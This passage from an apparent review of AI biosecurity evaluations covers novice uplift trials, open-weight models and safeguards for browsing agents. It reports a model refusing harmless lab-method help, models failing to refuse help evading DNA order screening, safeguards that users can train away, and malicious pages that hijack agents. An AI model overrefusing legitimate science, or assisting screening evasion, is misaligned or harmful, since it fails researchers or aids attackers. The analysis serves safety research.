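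The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says some developers have cited filtering to defend a release. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes strict filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open weights, but that assessment doesn't extend to halving the hazardous data. A developer's statement that it "reduced" hazardous data is hard to interpret without the amount removed and a test of what the model still knows.

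### Search tools outside the developer's control

A company that runs both a model and its browser can see each question, page and answer, and can block a site, close an account or change the model. In autumn 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off and found that it rarely refused to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Before the public release, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. Companies can also adjust a hosted model's behaviour after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless biology prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

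Users of an open-weight model can connect it to a browser without the developer's permission. The developer receives no record of what the model searched for or wrote, and can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Search engines and websites still receive the individual requests, but not the conversation that led to them. If the user has the model search a saved collection of papers instead, no outside company sees anything.

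*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a harmless example. Its author wanted help with a method that removes human DNA from patients' samples so that laboratories can identify infections more easily. The author gave six models tools for searching and reading PDF files, and Joshua Quick, a colleague with expertise in the method, graded their reports. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

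One question scored by one grader isn't enough to establish which model is best. Kimi K3 scored only 75% at a lower effort setting, a drop as large as the gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 5. But the example does show how easy it now is to turn an open-weight model into a research agent, and why a legitimate researcher might want to.

The largest open-weight models are hard to run privately. At half a byte per parameter, gpt-oss needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1,400. Many users will rent access from a hosting company, as the blog's author did through OpenRouter. Those companies could monitor requests or refuse customers, but a refused customer can try another company, and a well-funded attacker can rent or buy the hardware.

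### The open-weight models of late 2026

Open-weight models have improved greatly since gpt-oss. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In the company's tests, the model's overall performance was behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI released software for running agents at scale along with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October.

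Amazon (2026) published scores for its own open-weight model, Ergo, and its main competitors when it introduced Ergo on 1 December. On DeepSWE, a coding test, the open-weight models K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 77.9% and 74.2%, close to the 75.2% scored by Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, they scored 35.7% and 21.3%, far behind Fable 5.2's 70.2% but far ahead of the 6.3% scored by GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship of the spring.

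In April, SecureBio (2026) found that GPT-5.5 outscored the human experts on all four subjects on which SecureBio had tested gpt-oss. If the best open-weight models have caught up with GPT-5.5 in biology as they have in coding, they are well past o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison when it decided gpt-oss was safe to release. The coding scores make this reasonable to expect, but they can't confirm it. Wallace and colleagues had warned that, at the existing pace of progress, even small open-weight models might reach the High level.

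Developers and governments have concentrated on hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro, and describes no similar step for biology. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, below the 90.5% of a similar version without the safety measures but still above its predecessor. Maier infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the effect may have been modest because removing data at that stage would leave whatever the base had already learned.

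The British and American institutes also focused their joint test of Kimi K3 on hacking, before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not cover biology. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It still trailed the best closed models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20.

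Reflection's small uplift trial did test an open-weight model, Beam. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 open and closed models on biology prompts they should refuse, and refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. Because users can train refusals away, testers who wanted to run a biology test comparable to OpenAI's on Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo would first have to remove the model's refusals and give it a browser.

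## Novices with AI or the internet on computer-based biology tasks

Testing a model alone doesn't show how much of its ability a beginner could use. In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues had beginners solve biology problems on a computer, with AI models or with only the internet. The researchers came from SecureBio, the University of Oxford, the University of California, Berkeley, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

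### The participants and the tests

Ten of the 57 participants, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months. Each alternated between AI and the internet alone from task to task, so an unusually able person contributed to both sets of results. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long coding tasks. Each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

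Zhang and colleagues classed participants as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Not all were complete beginners; one person in the internet-only condition mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which may have helped them when they had AI.

| Test | Subject | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Virology experiments that have gone wrong | 60 | 1.5 hours |
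| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures and protocols | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World-Class Biology | Specialist research questions | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 18 | 4 hours |
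| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding, for example to control simulated laboratory equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design task in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants could stop before reaching these limits if they had made no real progress since their last best guess, which they submitted every 30 minutes. They earned $28 or $50 an hour, and most of those on the written tasks got no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have.

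In the internet-only condition, participants could search the web but not use language models, and they used Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. In the AI condition, they could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through.

### How large the gain was

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is only about three and a half times as high. The two statements are compatible because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong:

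Odds = p / (1 − p)

At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, and turning that back into a probability gives

p = 0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%

The same calculation with the ends of the interval gives 12% and 27%. By the uplift formula, AI added roughly 12 or 13 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 22. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. If half of the internet-only answers had been right, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%, which is 1.6 times as high.

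On the VCT, the average score was 0.051 with the internet alone and 0.277 with AI. On the human pathogen test, the scores were 0.104 and 0.413. Both tests require people to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Guessing at random on each statement gives a fully correct answer 6% of the time with four statements and 3% with five, so the internet-only novices may have done little better than guessing on the VCT. All-or-nothing marking can hide partial knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections each person would have needed to change to be right. By that measure, too, the novices with AI were closer at every checkpoint.

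Comments from the internet-only participants suggest that finding pages was only part of their difficulty. One wrote that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand", and another resorted to Reddit. Extra time barely improved the group's scores, whereas novices with AI improved over time on most tests. The internet-only participants had hours of web access and still could not answer most of the questions, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that the information is already public.

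Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts averaged 0.222 on the VCT and 0.310 on the human pathogen test. They did better than novices with AI only on molecular biology, scoring 0.325 to the novices' 0.253. This comparison doesn't show that AI gives a beginner an expert's skill, because the experts could use the internet but not AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90.

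On one coding task, participants with AI averaged 0.778, compared with 0.167 for the internet-only group. On another, both groups scored zero.

AI users did better on seven of the eight tests, which is convincing evidence that AI helped, but the size of the effect is less certain. All the written answers came from the same ten people, who knew when they had AI and may have tried harder or given up sooner depending on whether they had it.

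### When everyone had the right paper

The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the internet-only group scored 0.582 and the AI group scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups began with two hours to read a published paper that described the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues think this changed the task from finding the literature to interpreting it, which removed much of what AI could have contributed.

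If they are right, the result supports O'Brien and colleagues' withdrawn footnote in one respect, since people who already had the right document did no better with a model. But the study tested about 15 participants on a single task, and the instructions were accidentally missing a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part. The AI group did better on one of the six parts and worse on three.

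Zhang and colleagues also gave the task to four models working alone, with web access but without the paper. The models consistently found suitable literature, so a browsing model could have replaced the researchers' help in providing the paper. However, the study did not test novices who had to find the paper themselves.

### What the model's browsing contributed

The AI group had ordinary web access as well as AI. After each task, participants filled out a form about where they had to use an internet search instead of a model. Several described checking a model's answer against other sources, one of them after Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers. The study therefore compares AI plus the internet with the internet alone, as the uplift formula requires.

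At least one of the AI tools, Google's research agent Gemini Deep Research, could browse the web. Participants could ask it for one report an hour, and they used it on 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. Zhang and colleagues don't mention web access for the other models, and one participant complained that the models had no current internet access. Most of the AI help probably came from the models' stored knowledge, combined with whatever the participants looked up themselves.

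The published results don't separate the two kinds of help. Suppose Deep Research had produced the entire gain. The other 62.5% of tasks would then have stayed at 5% accuracy, and the tasks with Deep Research would have needed an accuracy of about 37% to bring the average up to 17%:

(17% − 0.625 × 5%) / 0.375 ≈ 37%

Web search is unlikely to explain the novices' uplift, because models did well on the written tests with no sign that they had a browser. Models alone scored 0.492 on molecular biology and 0.605 on LAB-Bench, while novices with AI scored 0.253 and 0.422. A novice who copied those models' answers would have gained more than the participants did. On questions like these, a model's stored knowledge is probably enough to produce most of the uplift.

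Comparing scores on tasks with and without Deep Research would not show how much it helped either, because participants chose when to use it and may have saved it for the hardest questions. To measure its effect, the researchers would have had to randomly assign which tasks came with a browsing agent.

Participants' own ratings are only a rough guide to which kinds of help mattered. They rated conceptual explanations the most useful form of help in 35% of responses and information retrieval in 25%. "Retrieval" could mean either asking a model to recall a fact or having it search the web. Zhang and colleagues suspect that correcting major errors contributed more than participants realised, but their estimate of how much AI increased such corrections ranges from 6 to 67 percentage points.

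### Why novices did worse than the models they used

On most tests, the best model working alone outscored novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't rely on the models enough. According to a language model's labels of the participants' written comments, 83.1% of those with AI tried to verify the AI's answers, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. A beginner who checks a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one, though checking is normally sensible. The participants were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average.

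A test of a model alone may therefore overstate what a novice can get from it. The gap could shrink as people learn when to trust a model, and an attacker who has read the test results would already know which model's answers to copy. Models have also improved. Working alone, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, more than twice what the novices with AI scored in 2025.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with novices using AI scoring 0.278 and the best model alone scoring 0.211. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the value of working back and forth with a model, but on 18 questions the difference is only about one correct answer. Some participants also found full questions from this test and LAB-Bench online. The researchers stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions online, and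 asked them not to look at the answers.

Refusals seem to have hindered few participants. In 89.6% of cases, the labels showed no difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The labels are weak evidence for that conclusion. The form had no direct question about refusals, so participants could have met some without mentioning them. The label "LLM refusal" was also applied to 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the internet-only group, who had no model to refuse them. Each case may be one person's work on one test, since all the published percentages for the AI group fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of participants.

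SecureBio leaves overtly hazardous material out of the VCT, so models have less reason to refuse. On Long-Form Virology, which was closer to misuse, two of the four models that worked alone refused most or all of the prompts. Scale AI suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, but no group in the study received such answers.

### Anthropic's planning trial

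Anthropic ran a much smaller trial that was closer to a real attack, described in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards and its Research feature, which searches the web in many steps. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

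| Group | Average score | Score relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The last column, which Anthropic calls "uplift", is a ratio of marks, not a change in anyone's chance of success. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If a plan needs ten steps and fails when any one is wrong, a plan with six correct steps gets twice the marks of a plan with three, but neither would work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures. This is an improvement because an attacker would have fewer mistakes left to correct.

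Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below both thresholds, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3, the stronger protections it uses for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. Combining the most extreme values in the table's ranges would give a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. That exaggerates the likely error, but a result of 2.53 is still only weak evidence that the true ratio is below 2.8.

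The trial can't show what the Research feature contributed, because no group had Claude without it. Both Claude groups could use the same search tools, yet the Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group. Unless the groups happened to differ in ability, search access alone was not enough, and the quality of the model also mattered. Anthropic notes that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier and probably weaker version of that model.

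A 2023 RAND experiment of similar design found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes its own different result to better models. Better models are probably a large part of the explanation, but RAND's teams also had models that refused many requests and probably couldn't search the web. Anthropic's participants had neither problem.

Anthropic has since stopped trying to rule out that its models can give this kind of help to people with basic training. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the company already treats several Claude models as able to do so, so it now focuses its assessments on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

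### Whether such tests measure the risk

Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. By Epoch AI's count, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most of the public sets. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because real work is more complicated than answering questions. Some questions also match an attacker's situation poorly, since someone stuck on one of ProtocolQA's altered protocols could look up the correct version.

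Trials with people avoid some of these problems, but can be hard to judge because too little is published about them. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic published neither the marking scheme for its planning trial nor the reasons for its thresholds. The threshold for significant additional risk was a ratio of 5 between the scores of the group using AI and the internet-only group. Since the internet-only group scored 25%, the group using AI would have needed 125%, which no model could have made possible if marks stop at 100%. Outsiders also can't tell how one company's model would have done in another company's trial.

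The most fundamental objection is that someone who writes a good plan may still lack the manual skill, equipment or materials to carry it out. Neither Anthropic's trial nor the novice study tested whether participants could do the physical work. Ho and Berg take this objection seriously but think sceptics may overstate it. Manual skill is only one kind of tacit knowledge, and virology experts don't treat it as clearly more important than the other obstacles. Many people also have access to laboratories already. For these reasons, Ho and Berg think Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, despite their criticisms.

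SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends the tests as a middle level of evidence, better than theoretical argument and weaker than laboratory trials. SecureBio builds many of these tests, so it has an interest in the matter, but its argument is sound as far as it goes. A test result can change the odds that a model is dangerous without proving it either way:

New odds = old odds × P(result if dangerous) / P(result if not dangerous)

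Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could give novices dangerous help, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, while a harmless one would pass it half the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 17%. If it fails, the chance falls to about 1%. The test is much better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. Once the test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes whether dangerous or not, a pass barely changes the odds.

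A model's failure on a test rules out danger only if the testers brought out its full ability. SecureBio lists web search among the tools that can substantially change a score, so a model that fails without web search might pass with it. SecureBio also warns that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

Cost is the main practical argument for these tests. SecureBio estimates that a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, while a laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions and can't be repeated for every new model. It proposes using a few large trials to find out which test scores best predict success in the laboratory, then running those tests on each new model. So far, SecureBio considers only one trial large enough for this purpose, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance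 on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices did the physical work themselves.

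## Novices with AI or the internet in a real laboratory

Someone who has found the right instructions still has to carry them out. In summer 2025 Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps beginners do that. The trial is the largest public experiment of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the results.

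### The trial

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with only the internet. Each group had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

The five tasks modelled a viral reverse genetics workflow, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), DNA assembly, production of a harmless virus, and RNA measurement. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

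Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but they were given only a goal for each task and had to work out for themselves how to reach it. The AI group could use current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the filters that normally screen for hazardous requests. For the internet group, Active Site blocked all known AI tools, including AI answers in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions or email an expert. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

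### Few people finished in either group

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. By the uplift formula, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The rounded success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

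| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

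AI probably helped with cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The evidence would be weaker under a stricter analysis, because Active Site did not correct for testing several tasks and used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI.

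Active Site also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. People can reach a later step only by completing the earlier ones, so the 22 results are not independent. If more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to lead at every later step. The AI group got further on average, but most of its members still didn't finish.

The few who did finish were probably unusually able. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed all three core tasks. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rate was about twice that in the AI group and three times that in the internet group, which suggests that the same people tended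 to succeed at both. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way, people with higher scores on a reasoning test did better, while prior biology experience made no clear difference. The average result for 77 students may therefore be a poor guide to what a single very capable attacker could do.

### How much uplift the trial rules out

Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change. The trial is much stronger evidence against a gain of 15 or 20 percentage points, which is well outside the interval.

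After seeing the results, Active Site combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, it estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, even though the AI group had done slightly worse on them, because the estimate for each task depends partly on the effects on the others. This approach is reasonable if AI helps with all laboratory tasks to a similar degree, but the DNA task gives some reason to doubt that it does.

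The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. They overestimated beginners even without AI, perhaps because after years of doing this work they had forgotten how hard it was to learn.

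On computer-based biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16. In the laboratory, the largest clear benefit was in cell culture, where the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But the studies had different participants and tasks, and some of the laboratory failures began with a mistake at a computer.

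### What the participants used

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website. They searched the web less than the internet group did, so the models replaced some of their searching, as GPT-4 had in OpenAI's early study.

Even so, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since users of three companies' models may have split their votes. But YouTube's ranking makes sense for tasks such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye, which are easier to learn from a demonstration than from a description.

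Between the second and eighth weeks, members of the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while members of the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have given a model more information than a beginner's description of what had gone wrong.

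The trial can't show what the models' own web search contributed, because it had no group with AI but without search.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico used a browsing agent more directly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get a common bacterium to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT o1, and the researchers encouraged them to use its deep research mode.

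On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports that four people with AI and three without it had succeeded after a second attempt, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to only two successes without AI. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt, so the final totals don't show what people could have done alone.

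The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Deep research seemed to solve this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. Someone using a machine may need only one sentence from the manual that a browsing model can find.

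The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that very few people can complete without AI, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. But Active Site's core tasks were so hard that almost nobody completed them even with AI, which made a benefit almost as difficult to detect as it would be if everyone could do them.

### Wrong advice from the models

The trial's low success rates seemed to support the view that beginners mainly lack manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a collaboration between SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation by reviewing the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on DNA assembly, where the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group.

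Before doing any physical work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices depend on information and reasoning, so AI should have been able to help. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most failures therefore appeared to happen at the laboratory bench.

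Many of the 56 had in fact requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and that another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked:

Success rate in the original analysis = 12 / 56 ≈ 21%

Success rate among those with the right pieces and method = 12 / 29 ≈ 41%

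The transcripts show that the models contributed to the wrong choices by frequently giving incorrect advice. The original study also reported this. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

If the models had led all 60 people to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the success rate. Better advice would not have removed the practical difficulty, since 17 of the 29 people with the right materials and method still failed.

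Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that models made in mid-2025, and that they coped much better with poorly written prompts. The second finding may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details a model needs. It may also help explain why models that outscored experts on written tests were of so little use in the laboratory. Experts write those test questions, using the correct terms and including all the relevant facts.

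In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what an AI safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the accuracy of advice. Their results support the claim that fewer beginners would start lab work with the wrong materials if they used a 2026 model. The results don't show how many more would succeed, because no published trial has tested novices on the same tasks with the newer models.

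### What a new trial would have to show

A new trial would have to show that people with current models complete the work more often than people with only the internet. It would also need enough participants to detect a realistic improvement. For the same false-alarm rate as in Active Site's trial and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

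n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. To detect a rise from 7% to 22%, each group would need about 90 people, slightly more than in 2025. A rise from 7% to 14% would take about 325 per group. Researchers could manage with fewer if they gave people more time or chose easier tasks, but easier tasks would be less like the work that an attacker would have to do.

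Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Like SecureBio, METR wants such trials to check what results on written tests mean, and it suggests running them about twice a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is relatively easy. Researchers could use the same setup to compare models with and without web search, though they would need more participants.

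Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Given that result, the median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters did not think such a result was likely soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

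### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people have been reassured by the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which an attacker can't look up. The Los Alamos researchers write that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person, and that people usually gain tacit knowledge through years of practice. OpenAI also describes learning laboratory work as a main obstacle for novices. On this view, a user whose model finds every relevant paper still has most of the work to do.

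Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They cite as one example a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. They argue that people can put the important elements of such a project into words, so language models can supply them. To support this, they questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the models' instructions accurate.

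The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people who try and fail seldom become case studies. Success in chemistry also may not carry over to work with living cells. The conversations with the models are weaker evidence about novices than about experts. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, while Active Site's beginners used newer models and often received bad advice.

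SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or find the cause of an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it.

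These estimates come from the scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, not from an experiment. The scientists also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills. But most of these students have teachers, and someone planning an attack would have good reason to avoid one.

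Active Site's trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher, though many people had expected it to be difficult because it relies on skills that beginners usually learn from a mentor. This fits Jia and colleagues' estimate for basic techniques. Yet only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They had only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and an attacker could spend much longer. The trial supports the view that the need for tacit knowledge slows beginners down considerably, but it was too short to show whether that barrier would last for a year.

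### How much tacit knowledge is online

How much of this knowledge a browsing model could find depends on why it is tacit. Jia and colleagues describe three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down or because it is hard to find. The second is physical, such as a steady hand or a sense of timing. The third is spread across a group whose members each know part of the work.

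The first kind is the most likely to be on the web, in forum posts, supplements to papers and notes on failed experiments. In the synthesiser repair, the warning about the two swapped pins was this kind of know-how until a repairer posted it. OpenAI's tests of deep research suggest that browsing can recover a little of this know-how, since it raised scores by a few points even on questions meant to have no answer online.

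Physical skill is harder to pass on in text, but video can convey part of it. The participants' high opinion of YouTube suggests that much of what beginners need to see is already public, and they found it without AI. A model can recommend a video or comment on a photograph of the result, but the user still has to practise. Better search would also do little to pass on knowledge spread across a team, unless its members have written it down or will answer questions.

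Active Site did not let participants ask such questions, even on public forums. A beginner outside the trial could describe a failed experiment to strangers and might get an expert's answer within a day. The internet alone may therefore offer more practical help than the trial's internet group received. If so, the trial overstates what AI adds.

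## Safeguards when the information is on the public web

An AI company can't take a hazardous paper off the web, but it controls the agent that would find and explain it. Filtering the training data is not enough, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous text supplied to them. The company has to act while the agent works, by limiting the sites it opens, checking its queries and the text it reads, and controlling what it answers. The company can also monitor each account's activity over weeks or months. These controls don't apply to people who run an open-weight model themselves.

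### Limits on searching and reading

OpenAI gave deep research a blocklist and prevents ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. A blocklist works best for sites with little legitimate use, since blocking scientific journals and archives would make a research agent almost useless to scientists. OpenAI also didn't let deep research construct web addresses or visit arbitrary ones. This was meant to stop malicious pages from tricking the agent into sending out a user's private data, but it also limits which pages the agent can reach.

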